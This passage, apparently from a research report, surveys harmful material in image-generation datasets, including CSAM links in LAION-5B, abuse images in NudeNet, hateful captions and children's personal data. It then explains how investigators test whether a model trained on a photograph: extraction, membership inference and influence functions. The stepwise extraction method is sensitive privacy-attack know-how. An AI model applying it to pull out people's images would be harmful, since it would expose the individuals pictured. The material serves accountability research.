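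LAION removed the 2,236 links to suspected CSAM together with tens of millions of other entries, so comparing the old and new versions of the dataset does not reveal which links were suspected. Anyone with an old copy can delete everything missing from Re-LAION-5B without knowing why LAION removed any particular entry. LAION suggests that child-protection bodies could similarly share hash lists by mixing in large numbers of irrelevant hashes.

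LAION can urge people to clean their old copies but cannot make them. Changing the list also doesn't alter models already trained on the pictures. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step is to withdraw "tainted models".

LAION and Stanford also disagreed about how the audit's findings should have been disclosed. LAION complains that it first heard of them from journalists, one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months. Security researchers normally warn the organisation concerned first, so that it can fix a problem before others exploit it. Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* says that LAION took the dataset down after receiving an advance copy of the audit,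 which fits LAION's account of short notice. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the study came out, and said he had not intended it as "some kind of gotcha".

LAION's complaint seems fair. It took the dataset down as soon as it heard, so an earlier warning would probably have stopped new downloads sooner, though it wouldn't have affected the copies people already had. Stanford had some reason to doubt that a private warning would work, because someone had taken seven months to deal with the 2022 report. Its team also reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which could try to get the pictures taken offline. That helps victims more than editing a list of links does, but the team could also have warned LAION earlier.

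### Who may look

Viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the US, and 404 Media reports that this applies to most researchers too. Online service providers must report apparent CSAM when they become aware of it but do not have to look for it, so a company that never checks its data has nothing to report. Marcus Rogers, who works on digital forensics at Purdue University, told 404 Media that "companies just don't want to know".

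These limits also make it easy to mistake a failure to find CSAM for evidence that there is none. Hardly anyone could lawfully have searched LAION-5B thoroughly, and Thiel told Hendrix that what people knew about the problem was "effectively anecdotal". Yet before the audit, the chief ethics scientist of the company hosting the dataset wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM in it and had found none.

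A few organisations have permission to go further:

- Canadian law makes exceptions for research, and US researchers sometimes ask colleagues in Canada to check material for them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection has since identified abuse images in another dataset.
- In Britain, the IWF has an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor, that lets it search for, view and keep CSAM for its work.
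- Rogers and a colleague at Purdue have law-enforcement status. They handle such material only in a secure police facility with cameras and its own protected network.

The legal position of dataset builders and their users is less clear. LAION distributed links, not the images themselves, and 404 Media found no settled answer on how US law treats a link to CSAM. Thiel wrote that having a copy of LAION-5B that includes the images, even one downloaded in late 2023, implies possessing thousands of illegal images. But he told Hendrix that the relevant laws usually deal with more intentional conduct than having a thousand illegal files among almost six billion, and that nobody was sure how they would apply.

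Data protection law can also require a developer to delete evidence. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said that Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, required the immediate deletion of CSAM data. Deletion protects the victims, but it also prevents investigators from examining the pictures a model trained on. If the developer recorded cryptographic hashes beforehand, and may lawfully keep them, a child-protection body can still check whether a known image was in the collection without anyone having to keep the image.

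## Other harmful content found in image datasets

A model can produce a degrading picture of a real person without training on anything illegal. Ordinary pornography, a racist caption or a family photograph may have contributed, and most researchers can lawfully look for these. Audits of such content can therefore be more thorough than those for CSAM, and some use random samples large enough to estimate totals. CSAM has also been found in a dataset that researchers use to build filters.

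### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites that researchers use to train programs to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025) reports nearly 680 images in it that the charity knows or suspects to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 of them show known victims. The charity matched the collection against known images and reviewed the results by hand. It did not look for CSAM that was new to it, so the true number may be higher.

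That is about one image in 1,000, whereas LAION removed about one link in 2.6 million from LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, because the Canadian count covers a wider range of material and LAION could find only exact copies. But a much higher rate is not surprising in a collection assembled to show nudity, so a small specialised dataset can be riskier than a huge general one.

NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works the charity checked, 13 used the images and 29 relied on the classifier. Some of the tools researchers use to detect explicit images may therefore have been trained partly on CSAM.

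### Pornography and hateful captions

LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, contains about 414 million captioned images. For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed everyday words into its public search page soon after the dataset's release. Words for nationalities and female relatives returned pornography, and some results showed rape. The search page used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, so CLIP's biases could explain part of the result.

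To check this, the three researchers searched the dataset's captions for three words, which referred to South Asian people, Latin American women and nuns, and found 89,051 entries. About 28% of these entries also had at least one of seven sexual terms in the caption or web address. LAION's safety label marked only 5% of that group as unsafe.

The 28% figure is probably too high. One of the seven terms was "hot", which also appears inside "photo" and "hotel", so a simple text search could flag a harmless holiday picture. LAION's label may therefore have been correct for some of the entries that passed. The search results are good evidence that the dataset contained violent pornography, but the word counts are a poor measure of how much.

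*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later audit, examined whether larger datasets contain proportionally more hateful captions. The team sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They used a language classifier to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, and counted those above 50%. The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one.

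The paper describes this as an increase of about 12%, which is cautious because it compares the top of the likely range for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the range for the larger one. The central estimates differ by about 15%.

It's less clear that size caused the increase. The audit compared only two datasets, and LAION built the larger one with a looser rule on how well a caption must match its image. Birhane and colleagues mention the looser rule as a possible explanation. The classifier's judgments are also debatable. It gave a 90% probability of hatefulness to a caption complaining that government spending would go to illegal immigrants, but some readers would call that caption a harsh political opinion. Such errors probably affect both datasets similarly, so the comparison is more reliable than the rate measured for either one.

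The audit also found harmless pictures with vicious captions, including some about sexual violence against women. After the team excluded every image that LAION's classifier rated unsafe, about 0.24% of the remaining captions still counted as hateful. An investigator who searches only the images will miss such entries.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, 2023) also reports a test in which models trained on the larger dataset showed stronger racial stereotypes than models trained on the smaller one. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which annotates the people pictured throughout that dataset, gives the example of Black and Latino men being labelled "criminal". The test used models that match images with text, so the result may not apply to image generators.

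### Photographs of identifiable children

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION-5B contained personal photographs of Brazilian children. A July report on Australia by Human Rights Watch (2024) described 190 photographs. One showed two boys aged three and four, and its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool. The researchers could not find this information elsewhere online. By September, the total had reached 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024).

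Human Rights Watch says it reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 entries. If those entries had been a random sample, about one in eight entries in the whole dataset would show an identifiable child from Australia or Brazil. That is implausible, so the researchers must have looked where such photographs were likely to be. Their count proves that the dataset contained these photographs, but it can't be used to estimate how many there were in total.

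LAION disputes part of the finding. It says that Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links, and that only some of them contained private information about children. LAION removed every matching link anyway, but did not publish how many it had confirmed. The figures of 399 and 720 are not directly comparable, because LAION counted links and Human Rights Watch counted children. Both organisations agree that sensitive details accompanied some of the photographs.

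Human Rights Watch also states that developers used these photographs to train models that people then used to make sexual deepfakes of other children. Its search found the photographs in the dataset but did not show that anyone trained on them. LAION denied that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data exactly. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photographs off the internet, and that this was the best protection against misuse.

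### Identity documents, résumés and faces

Removing a picture from the internet is harder than LAION's argument implies. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced a document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. The dataset's copy came from a second website, so deleting the original post would not have affected it.

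The dataset was CommonPool, which lists 12.8 billion captioned images from the web and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Its builders had warned in *DataComp* (2023) that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Hong and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1%). They used software to read any text in the images, flagged possible personal information and checked the flagged images by hand.

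In image datasets, researchers have found pictures of credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's. One photograph showed an unconscious child in hospital, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

Because the sample was random, the team could also estimate totals. For résumés it worked in three steps:

1. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters, of which 3,634 were still online.
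2. The team discarded illegible and obviously fake ones, leaving 805.
3. It looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news article matched at least three details. This left 168.

Multiplying by 1,000 gives about 168,000 for the whole dataset, with a likely range of 136,000 to 200,000. This is probably an undercount, because the keywords missed some résumés and many real people have no public profile to match.

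CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, using boxes that a face detector drew in advance. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. That suggests about 109 million images in the full dataset contain unblurred faces (likely range 100 to 119 million). Most of these faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, roughly 20 by 20, so the number of recognisable people is much lower.

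About 102,000 images in the sample also had location tags in their metadata. The team examined 5,000 of these and found that 28.6% gave the precise coordinates where the image was taken. Scaled up to all of CommonPool, that would be roughly 29 million images.

Medical images can also identify people. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds by comparing its images with 22 example pictures and 100 written descriptions, and by training classifiers to recognise scans. It found 833 scans, and text-reading software picked out names, locations, dates and phone numbers in them. People often post these scans to announce a pregnancy, and may not notice that the hospital has printed the patient's name in the corner.

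### How the choice of classifier changes the count

Estimates of how much of a web-scale dataset is "unsafe" depend on classifiers. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on the same two collections, one of AI-generated images and one of web photographs.

| Classifier | Unsafe, 7.94 million AI-generated images | Unsafe, 1.5 million web photographs |
|---|---|---|
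| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.8% | 3.4% |

For the AI-generated images, the highest estimate of the unsafe share is more than ten times the lowest. The classifiers define "unsafe" differently, so this gap does not show that any of them is wrong. LlavaGuard, for example, covers weapons, disasters and cruelty to animals as well as nudity. A claim that 1% or 10% of a dataset is unsafe therefore means little unless the auditor names the classifier and gives its definition.

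The web photographs came from a dataset that its builders had already filtered. *MONET* (2026) describes how they removed 1.29 million images that were missing from the cleaned Re-LAION release, then another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers had flagged as explicit. They then checked the 100 nearest neighbours of each of a few explicit images and found nothing more to remove. Yet at least one of Friedrich and colleagues' four classifiers flagged 6.1% of the photographs. Much of the difference is probably due to Friedrich and colleagues' broader definitions, because MONET's classifiers were meant to detect explicit content, not weapons or violence.

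### What automatic filters distort

Filters also remove harmless pictures, some kinds more often than others. The most influential filter for web-scale datasets is the CLIP filter, which LAION used to discard picture-caption pairs that didn't match, as measured by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. LAION started with about 50 billion pairs and kept fewer than 6 billion, so this step shaped LAION-5B far more than any safety filter did.

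*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined what the same kind of filter removes from CommonPool. The filter discarded entries relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries at higher rates. Some of these groups were already rare in the unfiltered data, and the filter made them rarer. The team had to infer who was in each picture from captions and automated labels, which are unreliable.

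Many images from pornography sites passed both the safety filter and the CLIP filter. The CLIP filter checks only whether the caption matches the image, so an accurately described pornographic picture can pass while a family photograph with a vague caption fails. If a filter removes most of the everyday pictures of a group and leaves the pornographic ones, pornography makes up a larger share of the images from which a model learns about that group.

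A second popular filter predicts how attractive people will find a picture. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset selected this way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the captions of about 1.2 billion images in that dataset with those of the roughly 625,000 top-rated ones. The top-rated images had more captions mentioning women than chance would predict, and fewer mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. In the top-rated group, 15,706 captions mentioned women and only nine used the word "transgender".

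The rate of harmful content in a published dataset may not apply to the part a developer trained on. For example, if 0.3% of the captions in a dataset are hateful, the share in a filtered subset could be higher or lower. An investigator tracing an image therefore needs to know which filters the developer used, and preferably to have the list of entries that remained after filtering.

### Why the findings come from open datasets

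Outsiders have been able to download LAION-400M, LAION-5B, CommonPool and NudeNet. Human Rights Watch says that it could do its research only because LAION's dataset was open, and that privately owned datasets "continue to go unexamined". Birhane and colleagues make the same complaint in their 2023 audit about the data behind several models from Google and OpenAI.

The lack of findings about closed datasets therefore doesn't show that they are cleaner. Many companies also collect images from the web, so they probably collect much of the same material. Their filters may be better than LAION's, and they can afford more manual checking, but outsiders cannot verify either. Amazon's reports of suspected CSAM are a partial exception, but outsiders misread the numbers until Amazon explained them.

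This arrangement discourages openness. LAION attracted public criticism and lawsuits over a dataset that anyone could inspect, while companies that published nothing about their data avoided such scrutiny. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the company described the data for a 2024 model only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic images and filtered public ones. They suggest that criticism of LAION may be one reason for the secrecy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit could make companies more secretive.

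Open datasets also help harmful material spread. People had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets about 2.2 million times by the 2025 audit, and a stalker can find a woman's photographs with the same search tool she uses to find them herself. LAION argues that openness is still safer because outsiders can find problems and get them fixed. Its removal of the children's photographs supports that argument.

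Auditors also need storage and computing power, in addition to access. Downloading LAION-2B-en takes 6.2 terabytes of storage, and running classifiers on the dataset costs more than storing it. Birhane and colleagues could afford to check only a sample of the captions, and they call for public funding of computing power for independent auditors.

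## Testing whether a particular image was used when the dataset is closed

When a company keeps its training set secret, a woman who suspects that it contains her photograph can still test the model. She can try to make the model reproduce the photograph. This rarely works, but a reproduction would be strong evidence that the photograph was in the training set. She can also use membership inference to look for signs that the model handles her photograph better than one it never trained on. She can run this test on any photograph, but the results are much harder to trust.

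### Making the model reproduce a photograph

The best-known attempt at reproduction is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). The team used an early version of Stable Diffusion, whose training set was public, so it could check its results:

1. It searched the training set for images that appeared many times and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated.
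2. It generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total, using different starting noise each time.
3. For each caption, it looked for a group of at least ten near-identical pictures. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so such a group suggests that the model has memorised an image.
4. It compared the suspected copies with the real training images.

A distance measure confirmed 94 near-copies, and a manual check of the 1,000 most likely candidates found 13 more. The total was 107 near-copies from 350,000 captions, or about one per 3,300. The main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of the near-copies.

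Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training set. This is partly because the team searched mainly among heavily duplicated images, but it also tried the 10,000 most unusual training images and recovered none. Google's Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on less data, memorised more. The team recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images and three of its 500 most unusual ones, and none of those three had a duplicate. Another 1,280 copies came from small models that the team had trained itself on tiny pictures, and these are included in the total of more than a thousand that people often cite, as Gu's survey does.

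Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, had already looked for partial copies by generating pictures from 9,000 random training captions and comparing them with 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training images. About 170 pictures (1.88%) scored above the similarity level at which the team saw a lot of copying. This rate is higher than Carlini and colleagues' partly because it includes pictures that reused only an object or a background. One phrase from captions for wall art produced the same sofa about 20% of the time. The closely matched training images had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image. The true rate was probably higher, since the team searched less than 0.6% of the training data.

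None of the 9,000 generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. So if someone prompts a model with her photograph's caption and doesn't get the photograph back, she has learned very little, because a different prompt might still produce it. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier extraction methods relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering. Someone who suspects that a particular photograph was used can compare it with the model's output, but when the dataset is closed she has to guess the caption.

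### When models memorise

More recent research helps to explain why copies are rare. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The models drew good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or 300,000 steps for a set of 1,000, so a developer who stopped training on that set at 200,000 steps would get good faces without copies. Copying started later with larger sets even when every model had processed each photograph equally often, so repetition alone did not explain the delay.

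Because of this early stopping, Marion and Wu call the question of why large models don't memorise "largely resolved". Early stopping explains this for the typical image, but Stable Diffusion still copied some images that were heavily duplicated in its training data. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that models often reproduce only part of their training data and also generate new pictures.

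It is hard to predict which images a model will copy. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), models trained on celebrity photographs memorised faces with common features earlier than unusual ones, but Carlini and colleagues found that unusual images were easier to extract from Imagen. An investigator therefore can't tell whether a model has memorised a photograph from how distinctive it looks. The 2026 experiments used far smaller datasets than commercial generators do, so they don't show how many images a current generator has memorised.

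A model can respond differently to its training images even if it never copies them. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) found that models reconstructing noisy images made smaller errors on their training images than on comparable images they had never seen. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. Membership inference tries to use this difference to determine whether a single photograph was in the training data.

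### How membership inference works

The basic test has three steps:

1. **Compute the loss.** The tester measures the model's error in predicting noise added to the photograph, as in training. Repeating this with fresh noise and averaging the errors makes the result less dependent on luck.
2. **Compare it with a reference.** A clear blue sky is easier to denoise than a crowd, whether or not the model trained on it. The tester therefore needs to know what loss to expect for a similar photograph that the developer did not use.
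3. **Set a threshold.** If the loss is far enough below the reference, the tester concludes that the developer used the photograph. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more photographs that the developer did use.

The test's accuracy depends on how much noise is added, because the model predicts the noise well in any image when there is very little and badly in every image when there is too much. Carlini and colleagues got their best results at steps 50 to 300 out of 1,000.

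The simplest reference is a set of images that the developer did not use. A more accurate method uses shadow models, which imitate the target model and train on random parts of similar data, some with the photograph and some without it. The tester fits a bell curve to the losses from each group and calculates how well each curve explains the target model's loss, $\ell$:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{trained with the photograph})}{p(\ell\mid\text{trained without it})}$$

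A ratio above 1 is evidence that the developer used the photograph. Using 16 shadow models of a small generator, Carlini and colleagues detected 71% of training images and wrongly flagged 1% of unused ones.

Shadow models are impractical for large generators. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at $600,000, and an outsider would also need data similar to the secret training set.

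Even the basic test requires the model's noise predictions, which commercial services don't normally provide. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes a test that needs only the finished pictures. On Stable Diffusion, given one image used in training and one that wasn't, the test would rank the used one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also reports results for DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, but outsiders can't fully check them because they have no complete list of those models' training images.

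### What a positive result is worth

Most images that anyone might test were never in the training set, as Rezaei and Liu (2020) point out in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*. False alarms can therefore outnumber correct detections, as they can with CSAM classifiers.

Suppose someone tests 10,000 photographs and the developer used 1% of them. The test detects 20% of used photographs and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones.

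| | Photographs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 100 | 20 |
| Not used | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 119 |

Only 20 of the 119 flagged photographs were in the training set, so the probability that a flagged photograph was used is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.20}{0.01\times0.20+0.99\times0.01}\approx 17\%$$

A positive result raises the probability that the image was used from 1% to 17%, but about five out of six positive results are still wrong.

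The answer depends heavily on what the tester knew beforehand. If the photograph came from a website that the company admits to collecting, the starting probability might be 50%, and the same positive result would raise it to 95%. A negative result would lower it only from 50% to about 45%, because the test misses 80% of the photographs that were used in training.

This is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommend judging a test by how much it detects at very low false-alarm rates, such as 0.1%, instead of by its average accuracy. The method in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) limits the expected share of positive results that are false, which is 83% in the example above. That helps someone screening thousands of images, but the limit is an average over all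 the positive results, so a person can't use it to determine whether the result for her own photograph is right.

A 20% detection rate is also high for a single image. Dubiński and colleagues ran four existing tests on eight image generators at a 1% false-alarm rate. Average detection rates ranged from 1.03% to 2.18%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. With a 2% detection rate, a positive result in the example would raise the probability from 1% to only about 2%.

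### Why earlier tests looked better

Many studies reported much higher detection rates. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found two reasons. Some studies used models that had trained on the same small dataset hundreds of times, which makes training images easy to recognise. Others took their training images and unused images from different collections.

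In earlier tests on Stable Diffusion, researchers took training images from LAION and unused images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Liang and You repeated this comparison using one of the loss-based tests, which detected 31% of the training images at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they took both groups from LAION, the detection rate fell to 1.3%.

The first result had little to do with training. LAION and COCO contain different kinds of pictures, and Liang and You built a classifier that, without using Stable Diffusion, correctly identified 90% of the LAION images and mistook only 12% of the COCO images for LAION images. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) still compares LAION with COCO, so its results for Stable Diffusion may have the same flaw.

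Liang and You also tried tests that train a classifier on the model's internal signals. These tests detected more than half of the used images in the fairer comparisons, but they also wrongly flagged about 10% to 43% of the unused ones.

A test can also flag an image that was not used in training because it closely resembles one that was. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that this happens frequently. If a photographer took ten similar portraits and the developer trained on one, a test might flag all ten. In a copyright case about a single portrait, the developer could use this weakness to discredit the test. The weakness may matter less to the person in the portraits, who mainly wants to know whether the developer used any of them.

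### Why the false-alarm rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To prove that a developer used a photograph, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had trained the same model without the photograph. Measuring that would mean retraining the model many times without it, which an outsider can't do.

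Testers instead run the finished model on other images they believe the developer did not use, and count the false alarms. But suppose one photograph gets a low loss from half of all models that never trained on it, while the other unused images always get a high loss. The tester would measure a false-alarm rate of 0%, although the true rate for that photograph is 50%.

It is also hard to find suitable images for the comparison:

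- Images made after the developer collected its data are certainly unused, but they may show different events, fashions and styles.
- Images from just before and just after the collection date are more alike. However, the developer may have copied a particular website much earlier, in which case it used neither group.
- Images that the owner never published may be similar to the ones she did publish, but publishing a picture affects the rest of the web.

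Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A language model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still have a lower loss on "Harry Potter" than on "Leo Osborne", because so many people have written about the books. Similarly, other websites may crop, repost or imitate a published photograph. A model trained on those versions could have a low loss on the original even if the developer had excluded the original from the training data.

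The objection is convincing about proof, but the tests can still be useful. An investigator can tolerate some false alarms when deciding which of several companies to ask for records. A court deciding whether a company used a particular photograph needs better evidence, such as records it may order the company to disclose.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence from the model itself. One is a canary, a random mark that the owner adds to her picture before publishing it. For example, she could randomly choose one of 1,000 invisible marks and later measure how strongly the model responds to each. If the model did not train on her picture and the mark had no other effect on its training data, the chosen mark has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting the strongest response. A watermark is similar, but spreads a hidden signal across many items. Neither helps with a photograph that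 is already online without a mark.

The third kind is reproduction, which counts as evidence because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a near-copy of a detailed photograph by chance, though this doesn't apply to very simple pictures. When Carlini and colleagues searched for copies in their small models by pixel distance alone, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. They solved this by counting a match only if the training image was much closer to the generated image than the next most similar training images were.

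### Testing a whole collection

If the signal from one photograph is too weak, a tester can combine the signals from many. Dubiński and colleagues designed Copyrighted Data Identification (CDI) to do this, and presented it at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The owner supplies published pictures that the developer may have used, and an equal number of similar pictures that she never published.
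2. A neutral third party with access to the model computes several membership signals for every picture, including its loss at ten noise levels.
3. The third party trains a simple scoring program on some of the pictures to tell the two groups apart, then scores the rest.
4. A statistical test checks whether the published pictures score higher than chance would explain, allowing a 1% risk of error.

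The number of published pictures needed ranged from 70, for a model trained on about 80,000 images, to 6,000, for one trained on about 1.3 million. Because larger training sets required more pictures, a web-scale generator may require more than most individuals have. A picture agency could supply enough, unlike someone with 15 photographs on social media.

To check for false alarms, Dubiński and colleagues also ran CDI on two groups of pictures that had not been used in training. The average p-values were about 0.4, far above the 0.01 cutoff for a positive result. But both groups came from the same benchmark, so they were already similar. A photographer usually publishes her best work, so a scoring program that compares her published and unpublished pictures could learn to recognise better pictures instead of training images.

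CDI therefore deals with the weak signal but doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues' objection. A photographer could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random which of her future pictures to publish. But publishing them would still affect the rest of the web, and this method wouldn't help with her existing photographs.

A positive result also applies only to the collection as a whole. CDI can detect a collection even if the developer used only part of it, so the result doesn't show that the developer used any particular picture. The press release from CISPA, a German research centre involved in the work, overstates what CDI can show. It says that the technique can prove whether "specific images" were part of a model's training (*A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used...*, Koltermann, 2025).

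*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a collection a developer used, without requiring unpublished pictures. The researchers run each picture through a different type of image generator to make an altered version, which stands in for a picture the developer didn't use. Generated images contain faint traces of the generator, so the researchers also pass the originals through part of the same generator to add similar traces. They then calculate what mixture of used and unused pictures would best explain the membership signals.

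For one large generator, the estimates were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and testing 1,000 pictures took about 42 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. However, Łapacz and colleagues left out collections that the developer had not used at all, so their results don't show how often the method would wrongly implicate a developer. The results support using the method to estimate how much of a collection a developer used, once other evidence has shown that it used some of it.

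### Why most people cannot test illegal images

All these tests require the image itself, not just a hash, because the tester has to add noise to the pixels and run the result through the model. Most people, including most researchers, therefore cannot lawfully run them on CSAM.

Trying to reproduce the image doesn't avoid the problem, because the tester would be trying to generate an abuse image and the output could be illegal. Using shadow models would be worse, because someone would have to train them on the abuse image. A collection test could require thousands of abuse images.

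A body with legal permission to handle CSAM, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, could in principle test an open model on its own secure computers. It might have enough images for a collection test, but it would also need comparable abuse images that the developer had not used. Newly discovered images might differ from older ones for reasons unrelated to training.

If a model runs only on a company's servers, the charity would normally need the company's help to obtain the noise predictions. A company willing to help could instead compare the hashes of its training files with the charity's list. For known images, that would be much more reliable than any membership test.

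## Estimating influence from gradients

Even if a developer trained on a photograph, the photograph may have had no effect on a particular output. Someone who has the model's weights and its training images can estimate how much each image contributed to that output. The most studied methods do this with gradients. An image's gradient lists, for each weight in the network, how fast the loss on that image would change if the weight increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, so an image's gradient also shows the direction in which training on that image pushes them.

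### Retraining without one image

The most direct way to find out whether a training image mattered is to run the full counterfactual test, called leave-one-out retraining. The investigator retrains the model without the image and generates the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise. If the new picture is very different, the missing image was probably important. Georgiev and colleagues note that two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same starting noise, which makes the comparison meaningful.

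Testing images by retraining the model is expensive. Checking every image in a set of 50,000 takes 50,000 retrainings, and the investigator should repeat each one several times because training involves random choices. Dubiński and colleagues estimate that each training run of Stable Diffusion costs $600,000, so testing 100 photographs would cost at least $60 million.

Leave-one-out retraining can also mislead when the training set contains duplicates. If it holds two copies of a photograph, removing either one may change almost nothing, even though removing both would completely change the generated image. The investigator would have to remove both copies together, which requires knowing in advance which images are duplicates.

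### The influence function

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without retraining the model. The idea comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2024) adapted it to image generators.

Suppose that there are $N$ training images, and that $\ell_n(\theta)$ is the loss on image $n$ when the network has weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. Now let image $i$ count slightly less, by an amount $\varepsilon$:

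$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\right]$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary training, which gives the weights $\theta^*$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/N$ removes image $i$. The influence function gives the rate at which the best weights change as $\varepsilon$ starts to rise from 0. We can then estimate the effect of removing the image by assuming this rate stays constant until $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/N$.

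At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all $N$ images. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, and then setting $\varepsilon$ to 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_{\text{without }i}-\theta^*\approx\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

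An investigator cares about the picture, not the weights. The last step is therefore to choose a measurement $m$, such as the model's loss on the generated picture, and calculate how the shift in the weights would change it:

$$\text{influence score of image } i=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

- $\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training image. It gives the direction in which the weights start to move when the image counts for less.
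- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around $\theta^*$. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks the movement in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other images hold the weights in place there. It enlarges the movement where the loss is nearly flat.
- $\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in the measurement.
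- $1/N$ is the image's share of the training set.

If $m$ is the loss on the generated picture, a positive score means that removing the training image would make the model worse at denoising that picture, so the training image helped the model produce it.

The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights achieves it, but neural networks usually meet neither condition.

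### A worked example with four numbers

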